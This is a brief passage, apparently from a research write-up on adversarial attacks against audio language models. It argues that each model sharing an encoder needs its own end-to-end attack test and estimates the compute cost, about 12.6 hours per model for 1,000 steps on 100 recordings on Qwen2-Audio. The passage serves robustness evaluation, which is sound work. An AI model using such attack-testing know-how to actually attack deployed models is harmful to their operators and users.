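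Every model that uses a shared encoder needs its own end-to-end attack test, even if training never involved a backbone. At the speed measured on Qwen2-Audio, 1,000 attack steps on each of 100 recordings would take about 12.6 hours per model. Running four attacks, as Mousavi and colleagues did on their speech classifiers, could take about four times as long.
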